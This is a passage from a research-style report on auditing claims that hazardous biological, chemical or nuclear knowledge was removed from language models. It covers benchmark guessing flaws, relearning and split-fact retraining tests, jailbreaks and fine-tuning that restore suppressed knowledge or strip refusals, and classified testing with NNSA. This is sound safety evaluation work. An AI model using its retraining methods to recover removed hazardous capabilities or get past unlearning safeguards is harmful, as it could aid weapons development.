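A multiple-choice test can also credit a model with knowledge it lacks. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in such tests, illustrates this with four options: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only these options, without the question, might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to recycle, guess that the question was about recycling, and reason its way to the same answer.

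WMDP contains many clues of this kind. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) put the figure at 42%, and found that options such as "All of the above" were usually correct. The same work tested a small Google model, gemma-2b-it, with the four options in all 24 possible orders. The model got 172 questions right in every order, but consistent correct answers may not show knowledge, because it still got 39 of those 172 right in all 24 orders when the researchers deleted the question and left only the options.

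A person who knew no biology but was good at exams could score 46% on the WMDP biology questions by using clues in the questions, whereas the models altered by RMU scored between 31% and 34%. RMU may therefore have removed some of their ability to use clues, along with any knowledge. Another result in the Center's paper fits this explanation. An altered Yi-34B produced gibberish when the researchers tried to force a hazardous answer out of it. Part of a large drop in score can come from the model no longer working normally on the subject, and an auditor should not count that part as lost knowledge.

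Not every model uses the clues. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only 33.7%, so it can't have been choosing the longest option very often. An auditor could measure how much guessing contributes by running the test with the questions deleted on both the filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart. If the two score equally well on the options alone, a difference on the full test is more likely to reflect knowledge.

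O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false documents about biology, expecting scores to fall further. Instead, scores often rose for models whose training data had already been filtered. The false documents can't have taught these models the right answers, so the researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models pick up on clues in the questions.

Correct guesses may also look like the return of removed knowledge. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 cybersecurity questions from WMDP after an attack on an unlearned model. Accuracy had risen on 21 of them. The correct answer was the longest in 11 of those 21, but in only one of the other seven. These numbers are too small to prove much, but some of the questions are easy to guess. For example, the correct answer to a question about what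 the "max_len" setting does in a program for testing software is that it sets a maximum length.

O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected versions of the biology questions. For the first, they gave three other language models only the answer options and dropped the 405 questions that all three got right, which left 868. If the models had guessed randomly and independently, all three would have been right on about 20 questions.

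The second version has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjust for the answer's length, and count the question as correct if the right answer scores highest. They dropped questions that make no sense without the whole list, such as those about which option is "the most" of something. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version. That is stronger evidence of missing knowledge than a low score on the original WMDP, because the model has fewer clues to use.

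The first correction may discard some good questions. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) studied the written reasoning of models that saw only the answer options. Some relied on shallow clues, but others recalled relevant facts or worked out the missing question and answered it. Models can therefore sometimes answer from the options because they know the subject very well. Such questions are especially valuable in an audit of removal, so it makes sense to report the score on the 405 discarded questions separately. Neither correction changes the subject matter, so even a perfectly written question can't establish whether the model knows facts that the question doesn't cover.

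### WMDP in the safety reports of 2026

Developers were still using WMDP in 2026, mostly to describe how much their models knew. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 62.4% on the chemistry questions for Beam, an open-weight model released by an American laboratory. The open models in the comparison ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection said Beam's result showed "limited WMDP-related capabilities", which is fair only by comparison with the other models. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, a score of 62.4% means Beam knew about half of the answers.

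Reflection did not offer the score as evidence of removal. Its filtering of Beam's training data dealt with personal information and sexual content, among other things, and it plans to add filters for individual harms. Reflection also said that WMDP's questions leave out information too sensitive to publish, and that a forced choice between four options doesn't test whether a model would help an attacker in conversation or could combine its knowledge over many steps. A high score therefore does not prove that a model could help make a chemical weapon.

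These are reasons not to read too much into a high score, but an audit of removal must avoid reading too much into a low one. The benchmark's own paper draws too strong a conclusion from low scores. It says that a model with a high score may be safe, but that models with low scores "likely lack the knowledge" needed for misuse.

For biology, Reflection used tests from the research group SecureBio instead of WMDP. One of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical laboratory problems and excludes explicitly hazardous material, so it is also a proxy. Guessing is much less likely to succeed on this test, because each question lists four to ten statements and the model has to select all and only the correct ones. A random selection would be right once in 16 attempts with four statements, and about once in 1,000 with ten.

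Reflection also ran a trial in which 20 novices each used one of two models to draft a plan for a dangerous laboratory project. The experts who wrote the marking scheme left out several key steps so that the scheme would not become an information hazard. The drawback is similar to that of a proxy question, since the marks can't measure how well a plan handled the missing steps.

Amazon used WMDP to measure whether a model can recall hazardous knowledge, and harder tests to measure laboratory troubleshooting and planning (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*). Nova 2.0 Lite scored about 82% on WMDP biology, the same as the older Nova 1.0 Pro and close to the 82.2% that GPT-4 scored in the original WMDP paper. On the more demanding Virology Capabilities Test, Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% and Nova 1.0 Pro scored 15%,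 a difference that WMDP biology did not show.

High scores by ordinary models are less of a problem when a test is meant to check whether knowledge was removed, because a filtered model's score has plenty of room to fall.

Amazon's most worrying finding about Nova 2.0 Lite came from a study in which the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested whether the model helped nearly 800 participants plan attacks. The model remained below Amazon's overall danger threshold, but it meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of plans involving radiological weapons, and Amazon added safeguards in response. A WMDP score could not have revealed this problem because the benchmark has no radiological questions.

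## Testing whether removed knowledge can be retrained, and controlling what the test produces

A model that fails every question about a subject may still hold knowledge that the questions don't elicit. A linear probe of the model's internals can miss this knowledge too. The Center for AI Safety found almost nothing when it tried a linear probe on its RMU models, but Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that jailbreaks still extract hazardous knowledge from those models.

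In a relearning test, the evaluator trains a copy of the model on the removed subject, periodically asking the questions again. A little training usually brings back knowledge that the developer only suppressed, because it only has to undo the suppression. If the knowledge is gone, the model has to learn the subject from the training text, which takes longer and depends on how well the text teaches it.

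The evaluator is therefore judging how quickly the score recovers, and needs a baseline. Without one, nobody can say whether recovery after 500 training steps (a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text) is fast or slow. The best baseline is a model that never had the knowledge, put through the same training. If the audited model's score rises much faster than the baseline's, the removal probably left some of the knowledge in place.

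Better training text makes the test more convincing, but both the text and the retrained model are then more dangerous to keep.

### How much retraining a filtered model withstands

*Deep Ignorance*, the August 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, tested data filtering with a long relearning test. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more science.

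The strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.36% in the second. A less strict version had a classifier review the flagged documents in the second stage, which cut the share discarded in that stage to 4.96%. The loosest version used the classifier in both stages and discarded 0.94% of documents in the first and 2.02% in the second.

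To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on the Center for AI Safety's biology papers, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as the safeguards they had added to models that were already trained.

Those safeguards also failed an easier test. One of them, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores on the hazardous biology did not change. An auditor can therefore begin with harmless text. If training on it brings the knowledge back, the auditor has shown that the claim of removal is false without anyone opening the hazardous collection.

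Resistance to 10,000 steps of training is limited evidence that removed knowledge will stay removed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a large amount of training, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more with few extra resources. Their own attacks took about 17 hours each on two chips. They expect a real attacker to find good training text harder to get than computing power, although they add that the effect of putting more effort into such text is not well understood. If they are right about the scarcity, an evaluator who assembles an excellent collection of hazardous text has created what the attacker lacks.

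Filtered models can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt, and circuit breaking did help with this. Combining it with filtering largely stopped the models from answering questions about a biology abstract in the prompt. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. These results don't contradict a claim of removal, which is about what the weights contain. An auditor should still report this weakness to anyone planning to connect the model to a search engine.

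O'Brien and colleagues released their code and 18 models, including one trained on unfiltered data. They withheld the documents the filters removed, and the released models don't include those retrained on the biology papers. Releasing the unfiltered model was reasonable because the papers are published science and the model was weaker than others anyone could download. An evaluator working with real weapons-relevant knowledge couldn't release an unfiltered model, and without it other researchers couldn't repeat the comparison.

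### Removable modules under the same kind of test

Roland and colleagues ran relearning tests on their removable modules, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Their main experiments in 2026 covered seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They also trained a 26-million-parameter model on children's stories, using topics such as alien encounters as substitutes for hazardous fields.

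Their measure, the *compute ratio*, is the fraction of its training run that an ordinary model needed to predict text on a topic as well as the model under test does now. A ratio of 1 means that the model under test does as well as one trained on everything. For the stories, they retrained each model for 75 steps on 128 short passages from each missing topic.

| Method | Ratio on missing topics before retraining | After retraining |
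|---|---|---|
| GRAM, module switched off | 0.766 | 0.855 |
| Data filtering | 0.780 | 0.870 |
| Unlearning (a method called MaxEnt) | 0.840 | 0.983 |

The unlearned model recovered almost completely. The difference between GRAM and filtering is within the margin of error.

The ratio measures how well a model predicts the next word. Most of a story about aliens is ordinary English, which the filtered model had learned from other stories, so a ratio of 0.87 does not mean that the model knows 87% of the missing topic. An auditor would also want to know whether it can answer questions about the topic.

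The more realistic experiment used an 800-million-parameter model, and the removable fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The text came from public research and code collections. Again, GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, but retraining reversed most of the unlearning.

Roland and colleagues retrained on about half a million tokens per field, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used in *Deep Ignorance*. They describe this as a test against a limited adversary and expect that more text or computing would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models. Larger models were more resistant, but the attack on them was also relatively weaker, because the original training data grew with model size while the retraining text stayed the same length. There is good evidence that GRAM resembles filtering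 at this scale, but whether it would resist a determined attacker is still an open question.

GRAM may have an advantage when developers can't label all their data. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text, GRAM's ratio on the missing fields was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. They think once a module has specialised in a field, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that field. The comparison did not include retraining, so an auditor would have to check whether the advantage remains after retraining. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the work preliminary and says that none of the company's production models uses it.

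### Training on some of the facts and asking about the others

In an ordinary relearning test, the evaluator trains a model on text about a subject and then asks it questions about that subject. If the model answers correctly, the text may have taught it the answers. Deeb and Roger avoid this by splitting the removed facts into two groups, training the model on one group, and asking only about the other. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help the model guess the rest.

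They begin with a strict definition of removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, *θ* the weights of the trained model and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer completely if

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. In other words, the weights would look no different if the answer had been different. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so the test estimates it by trying to get the answers back.

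Suppose Fennick, the invented developer, has a model that can correctly state the colour of the front door at each of 100 invented lighthouses. Every door is red, green, blue or white, and the colours follow no pattern. Fennick applies an unlearning method to all 100 facts, after which the model's answers are no more accurate than chance.

1. The evaluator shuffles the facts, keeps 80 for training and sets 20 aside for testing.
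2. She trains a copy of the unlearned model on the 80 questions with their answers.
3. She asks the model about the other 20 doors. The training text said nothing about them, so a model without the knowledge should get about 5 right.
4. She gives the original model, from before the unlearning, the same training and the same 20 questions. It gets 18 right.

If the unlearned model gets 17 right, the recovery rate is 17/18, or about 94%. The chance of guessing that many correctly is less than one in ten million, so the colours must have been in the weights all along. The unlearning probably trained the model to avoid answering questions about lighthouse doors in general, and training it on 80 of them undid this for the rest.

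If the model gets 5 right, the recovery rate is 5/18, or about 28%. An evaluator who expected a rate of zero would misread this result, which comes only from guessing.

A score of 10 out of 20 would be harder to interpret, because the margin of error on 20 questions is about 22 percentage points either way. The evaluator can reduce the margin to about 10 points by repeating the test with a different 20 questions each time until all 100 facts have been tested. Each round has to start from a fresh copy of the unlearned model, so this produces five retrained models that all have to be guarded.

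She also has to check that the facts are independent. If every lighthouse on the north coast had a red door, a model could learn that from the 80 and apply it to the 20. Running the test on a model that never knew the colours would reveal this, because that model would score well above 5. Deeb and Roger ran this check with invented people and birthdays. Their uninformed model scored at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

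The main experiments used 628 facts for training and 157 for testing, and covered three unlearning methods, including RMU. The facts included the dates of historical events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The recovery rate was at least 88% for everything the models had learned in their original training, so the methods had hidden most of that knowledge and removed little of it.

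The split-fact test needs much less hazardous text than an ordinary relearning test. The evaluator trains the model on most of an existing set of questions and answers, so nobody has to collect thousands of papers or write a course on the subject. The 80 lighthouse facts would fit on two or three pages.

The auditor might be able to reduce the hazard further by training the model on proxy questions and saving the sensitive ones for the test, so that no sensitive answer enters the training text. One of Deeb and Roger's experiments suggests this could work. The training and test facts came from different groups of academic subjects with little in common, and accuracy still returned. Deeb and Roger did not try training on proxy questions and testing on sensitive ones, however. This method could only expose suppression that covered both kinds of question at once, so a good result for the developer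 would be weaker evidence of removal than usual.

A developer's unlearning method can look more effective than it is when the test consists of teaching a model harmless invented facts, applying the method to them and checking whether they come back. Knowledge added late may be easier to remove. Deeb and Roger taught models the birthdays in a short extra round of training, and for two of the three unlearning methods the recovery rate was below 35%. The same methods had failed on facts from the original training.

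The test is better at showing that knowledge was suppressed than that it was removed. If a method hid each fact separately, retraining on 80 of 100 facts might not recover the other 20, even though all 100 were still in the weights. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case by making a model hide some birthdays and not others. Retraining still raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, but the researchers are unsure how far this result generalizes.

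The test also works only for knowledge that divides into separate facts, so it can't assess skills such as working out why an experiment failed. A model that passes might still learn the subject quickly from a textbook, so an auditor who wants to know how much work an attacker would face still needs the ordinary relearning test.

### How OpenAI used outside experts

In 2025, before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, OpenAI retrained the larger one to be harmful. The company had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the model to stop refusing, then rewarding it for solving biology problems with a web browser. They were simulating an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing.

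The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and o3 was below the level OpenAI classes as "High" risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model had not reached that level either.

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, worked with OpenAI on some of the training data and two of the tests. SecureBio ran four more tests with the company. Outside biologists with doctorates wrote down procedures from their own laboratory work that were not available online, and 12 independent experts answered questions about these procedures to provide a human score for comparison. SecureBio and METR, which evaluates AI systems, were among those who commented on the study. The model card lists the recommendations OpenAI adopted and,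 separately, those it did not.

This division of labour is sensible when the retrained model is the most dangerous item. OpenAI did not release the weights, but the experts could still contribute questions, data and criticism. The company also described its training method only in outline, reasoning that this gave attackers little help. The drawback is that outsiders have to trust OpenAI's account of how hard it tried.

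The study did not test whether OpenAI's filter had removed anything. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training the model on the documents the filter discarded might raise its abilities further, but they did not run that experiment, which is the one an auditor of removal would most want. They compared the model with o4-mini, which had seen about twice as much biology data from certain sources, and the two performed similarly on biology. This suggests that halving the data had little effect, but it is weak evidence about filtering because a model may learn the same facts from the remaining half.

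They also used WMDP's biology and chemistry questions as training material. This was a reasonable way to make the model as capable as possible, but nobody can now use those questions to measure what the retrained model knows. An evaluator should decide which questions to reserve for the test before training starts.

### Who keeps the text, the weights and the logs

These studies include examples of safeguarding hazardous material, such as withholding discarded documents and retrained weights, but they give no rules for an auditor who holds real weapons-relevant text. Such rules must start from what a thief could do with each item.

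The retraining text probably needs the most protection. If an attack takes 17 hours on two chips, someone who steals the text can retrain an open-weight model in about a day. The evaluator should therefore use as little hazardous text as the test requires. She can start with harmless articles, then run a split-fact test, and use a full collection of hazardous text only if the model passes both.

The documents the developer filtered out are another possible source. Using them avoids gathering new material, and they are what the developer says the model never saw. But the set can be very large. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* would have removed roughly 35 million documents from the first stage of training, many of them harmless. The developer also decides what is in the set, and anything its filter overlooked will be missing.

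The test requires the text and the weights to be in the same place. If the evaluator sends her text to Fennick, the company acquires a hazardous collection and can filter for exactly that material next time. If Fennick sends its weights to the evaluator, she has to protect the company's main asset. A split-fact test makes the first option easier to accept because she has to send only the 80 training facts and can keep the 20 test questions until the training is over.

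The retrained weights can be more dangerous than the training text. Suppose Fennick had only suppressed what its model knew about tarrowine, the invented poison. Training on 80 facts might then bring back everything else the model had learned about it, including things the evaluator had never written down. She can't know in advance whether this will happen, so before training begins, the machine should be secure enough for a model with all of the original knowledge, however harmless the text looks. For nuclear weapons, the text might be Restricted Data, and on Zhang and Henderson's reading of the law, the retrained weights might be too. The test would then need secure government computing.

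Training software often saves copies of the model during training, and each copy saved after the knowledge returned needs the same protection as the final one. Some training methods store their changes in a small separate file, which is all a thief needs if the original weights are public. The evaluator and Fennick should agree beforehand on the score at which training stops, because training past that score mostly produces a more capable model.

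Once both sides have accepted the scores, the evaluator should delete the retrained weights so that she has fewer hazardous things to guard. This makes a later dispute harder to settle, since nobody can test the same model again. But if she keeps the retraining text, the settings and the starting weights, she can produce a very similar model when someone has a good reason to ask for it.

Evaluators can easily overlook the logs, which may contain samples of the training text, the model's answers at every stage and the settings that restored the knowledge fastest. Those settings amount to instructions for undoing Fennick's work. O'Brien and colleagues could publish their settings because they worked with proxy material. An evaluator with real hazardous text should protect the settings and transcripts as strictly as the text, and put the scores and the amount of training in a separate record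 that Fennick and later reviewers can read.

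## Cleared evaluators and secure facilities

Testing a model in depth for nuclear weapons knowledge requires having the developer's weights, classified information and people with security clearances in one place. NNSA and Anthropic did this for the Claude models in 2024. An audit of removal could reuse much of what they set up, although they were not testing removal.

### How NNSA tested Claude

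NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been tested in such an environment.

Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to prepare Claude for government use. Amazon had been building secure computing for US intelligence agencies since 2013, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this gave Anthropic a head start at the Pentagon. A developer without such a partner would first have needed to find a classified system that could run its model.

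NNSA's own staff acted as a "red team", posing as hostile users and trying to get dangerous help from the model. As long as the questions and answers stayed inside the secure system, they could ask about things that Anthropic's engineers were not allowed to know. They could also mark an answer right or wrong without disclosing a secret, because only cleared people would see the mark.

The pilot was due to run until February 2025. By November 2024, NNSA had moved on to testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already released to the public in June.

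Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that, to protect sensitive information, NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance". It also reports that Anthropic does not run its own nuclear evaluations or publish NNSA's results. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has almost the same paragraph. Both cards date the formal partnership to February 2024, two months before the testing that Axios described.

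Anthropic might learn from a high-level metric that a new model is more worrying than the last one, but not which answers worried the experts. That may be enough to decide whether to add safeguards, but it is much less useful to a developer trying to repair a data filter, who needs to know what the filter missed.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no section on nuclear or radiological risk, possibly because Anthropic had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first card under the revised policy, published in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, assessed the risk of chemical and biological weapons, while earlier cards had also covered radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has the same emphasis. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on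 that report, lists the report's three threat models as misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

Politics may also have played a part. During a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, President Trump directed federal agencies to "immediately cease" using the company's technology. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) noted that the NNSA had built a tool with Anthropic. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* quoted Jack Shanahan, a retired general, as saying that the government was already using Claude widely, including in classified settings.

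The missing section doesn't prove that the testing ended, but Anthropic had no nuclear tests of its own to replace it. A voluntary arrangement between one company and one agency can end over an unrelated dispute, and an audit that has to be repeated for every new model needs a more stable arrangement.

### The list of risk indicators and the filter

After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to see it. The list was probably controlled but not classified, since Anthropic's staff used it to build a commercial safeguard.

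Such a list can be useful without giving much away. Suppose the secret is which of four metals goes into a quillet, an invented weapon part. One indicator for Anthropic to look for might be a user who asks both how to choose a metal for a quillet and how to hide the purchase. An engineer could build a filter from that indicator without learning which metal is right.

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign. Testing it was difficult because NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted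 the classifier and repeated the process.

NNSA could check these labels more safely than it could have graded technical answers. Confirming that a prompt is harmful reveals that its subject is worrying, which is usually obvious anyway, but not whether any technical claim is true.

In the preliminary test, the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, these figures also show roughly how many of the prompts were harmful. If *p* is that share,

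0.052 × *p* = 0.038, so *p* ≈ 0.73.

With 300 prompts, that would mean about 219 harmful ones, of which the filter missed 11, and only 81 harmless ones. A filter that makes no mistakes on 81 harmless prompts could still have an actual false alarm rate of almost 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Even a small false alarm rate matters when nearly all real conversations are harmless. Suppose 10,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 10 of them are dangerous. The filter should catch nine or ten of those, but at a false alarm rate of 1% it would also flag about 100 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

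When Anthropic tried the filter on a portion of real traffic, events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and the filter wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The filter also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body the company helped found.

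None of this work tested whether knowledge had been removed from a model. NNSA's staff examined what Claude would tell them, and the filter checks conversations. A model with much weapons-relevant knowledge could do well in both if it refuses reliably.

### What an audit of removal could reuse

An audit of removal could copy the basic arrangement of the NNSA work, in which cleared experts question a model inside a classified system and the developer is allowed to see a summary. It would also need several things that Anthropic's accounts of that work do not mention.

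The evaluators would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and a matching model trained on unfiltered data. Anthropic often uses a version without refusals for its biology tests, so it should be possible to supply one to a government evaluator. The evaluators would also need a fixed set of questions with an answer key, because red teaming in which experts explore whatever interests them is good at finding problems but doesn't produce a score that can be compared between two models.

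Secure facilities and cleared evaluators are least equipped for retraining a model. A classified system that can run a model may not have enough computing power to train it, and its security staff would have to approve the training software. The work also needs an engineer who has a Q clearance and knows how to train language models. If the retrained weights count as Restricted Data, they can never go back to the developer.

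Suppose that Fennick, the invented developer, announces that its filtered model knows nothing about quillets. A classified audit might run as follows.

1. Fennick delivers the filtered model, the unfiltered twin and the software for running and training them. From then on, nothing leaves the classified system without a review.
2. Three cleared weapons scientists write 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The twin gets 70 right. The filtered model gets 27, close to the 25 expected from guessing.
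3. A cleared engineer trains a copy of the filtered model on 80 of the questions and their answers, then asks it the other 20. It gets 6 right, when guessing would give about 5.
4. A classification officer checks the wording of the result. Fennick receives one of three verdicts: removed, partly removed or still present.
5. The engineer destroys the retrained weights, and the scientists keep their questions for Fennick's next model.

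A verdict with three possible values reveals at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits about the answer key, however many questions there are. A full set of marked answers to the 100 questions could reveal up to 200 bits. The information from repeated audits adds up, but Fennick would need a great many audits to work out the key.

The drawback is that Fennick can't tell from "partly removed" what to fix. NNSA's list of risk indicators suggests a solution. After an audit, the experts could write a general description of the documents that Fennick's filter should catch, at a level Fennick's staff may read. The description would have to be broad enough not to single out the pages that contain real secrets, so the filter would also remove some harmless text.

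The experts could also search Fennick's training data inside the classified system for documents that got past the filter, and report only how many they found. This would be a useful check on the questions, which can cover only facts somebody thought to ask about.

Fennick has to accept that a copy of its weights will sit on a government machine. OpenAI has accepted something similar. Its reasoning models run on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

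### NNSA's cloud for Secret nuclear information

On 30 June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud computing environment that could host such tests. NNSA set it up with Amazon Web Services, and it is the first cloud authorised to process information up to Secret/Restricted Data across the agency's whole enterprise. NNSA (2026) says it will connect the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites, and support engineering, simulation and data analysis.

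The cloud will also house NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a national programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. NNSA described the cloud as a tool for its own work and did not mention testing commercial models.

In principle, the cloud could host the questioning stage of an audit. It is authorised for the right legal category of information, and weapons scientists at different laboratories could write and mark questions together without travelling. Amazon also has experience preparing a commercial model for classified use.

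The classification level may be a problem. NNSA tested Claude in a Top Secret environment, and a cloud authorised only for Secret information could not hold Top Secret questions. The audit would then have to use less sensitive questions or take place somewhere else.

The cloud is less suitable for retraining the model. NNSA built it so that people at many sites could share tools, but a model that has just relearned how to design a weapon part should be available to as few people as possible. Questioning the model in the cloud and retraining it on an isolated machine at one laboratory would probably be better. Either way, NNSA would have to decide that auditing a company's product is a proper use of the system, and someone would have to pay for the computing.

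### Biology and chemistry

AISI is the best-staffed government evaluator in biology and chemistry. Its roughly 100 employees come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and include former weapons inspectors and public health researchers, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously the top AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. AISI works with national security agencies and shares much of its research only with certain government bodies and companies.

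AISI can therefore draw on both published science and officials who know what is secret, and an audit in these fields needs both. Some of its researchers also have direct experience of relearning tests from working on *Deep Ignorance*.

AISI has no power to compel developers to cooperate, and its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models. These limits matter little for testing whether a model gives dangerous answers. But to audit removal, AISI would need to know what the developer filtered out and how, so that it could write questions from other sources. It would also need the matching model trained without filtering, if one exists.

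Recruitment is also difficult. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many have turned down offers worth millions from AI companies.

CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, far less than the £360 million the British government has put behind AISI. CAISI's remit is unclassified evaluation, so it depends on other agencies for classified knowledge. In November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, set up a taskforce on national security risks with several departments and ten of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. A network like this could help in an audit, because a laboratory scientist could warn CAISI that a question would touch on classified information before anyone runs it. CAISI has also worked directly with developers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a red-teaming exercise with CAISI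 that tested whether the model could give biology experts accurate protocols and workable ideas in a national security context.

Developers also hire outside specialists. Anthropic used biosecurity experts from the consultancy Deloitte, who spent three days questioning Claude Opus 4 and wrote 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic compared the model's answers with those of novices, people with relevant degrees and people with relevant doctorates. Two other biosecurity organisations, SecureBio and Signature Science, helped design longer tasks. This work requires no clearance as long as it draws on published biology.

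Evaluators' judgments vary a good deal. Claude Opus 4 beat the human experts on 17 of Deloitte's 33 questions, but Anthropic considered the result unreliable because people had marked the answers by hand. In the September 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it 0 out of 4.

If only one cleared chemist had been available, the result could have been either a serious warning or a finding of no concern, depending on who it was. A nuclear audit should therefore have several experts mark the same answers independently, even though cleared experts are harder to find. Multiple-choice questions with an agreed key would reduce disagreement, but someone still has to judge the free-text answers.

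Openness also makes it easier to find weaknesses in biological and chemical tests. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos 5.1, urged the company to develop new tests with third parties, expand its manual tests and conduct independent risk assessments. Outsiders can't write a comparable critique of NNSA's tests because they don't have the questions or scores.

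### Whether classified testing is practical and worthwhile

Very few people have a Q clearance, understand nuclear weapons and can train a language model, but an audit doesn't need one person who meets all three requirements. Weapons scientists can write the questions, and cleared engineers can do the retraining. A laboratory that already runs commercial models on its own supercomputer must employ some of those engineers. A good set of questions can be reused on many models as long as it stays secret.

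The expert time needed for marking is harder to reduce. A filter like Anthropic's could sort thousands of transcripts and pass the worrying ones to an expert, but in testing it missed about one in twenty harmful prompts, and it doesn't judge whether an answer is technically right. Experts would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

Getting a model into a classified system may also take time, even when the contract comes quickly. When the government blacklisted Anthropic in 2026, OpenAI announced within hours that it had signed a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, according to Scientific American. Security staff still have to approve the system that runs a model, and a developer that releases several models a year will not want to wait long for each audit.

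Once a system has approval, the next model should be quicker to install, especially if it uses the same software. Developers could also submit an unfinished version of the model. Anthropic already runs its slowest biology tests on earlier versions of its models, then uses automated tests to check that the final version has similar abilities. The same approach is reasonable for auditing removal if the filtering is complete by then, although the evaluators would have to repeat a few questions on the final model in case later training had restored the knowledge.

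CSIS warns that when AI companies and nuclear laboratories share infrastructure, hackers have more ways in, and those who can't get into a well-defended laboratory may attack a weaker partner instead. There is also a risk of escalation, because a foreign state might break in only to steal a company's model weights, and the United States might mistake the intrusion for spying on its nuclear weapons.

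An audit would create the kind of target that concerns CSIS, because it puts valuable weights and a nuclear answer key on the same machine. But it requires much less sharing than the scientific partnerships CSIS was mainly discussing. The company transfers the weights once, the evaluators return a short verdict, and the machine needs no connection to the company in between. An audit could also follow CSIS's recommendation to keep the most sensitive data within the laboratories. Closed networks can still be breached, so the evaluators should delete the weights when they finish.

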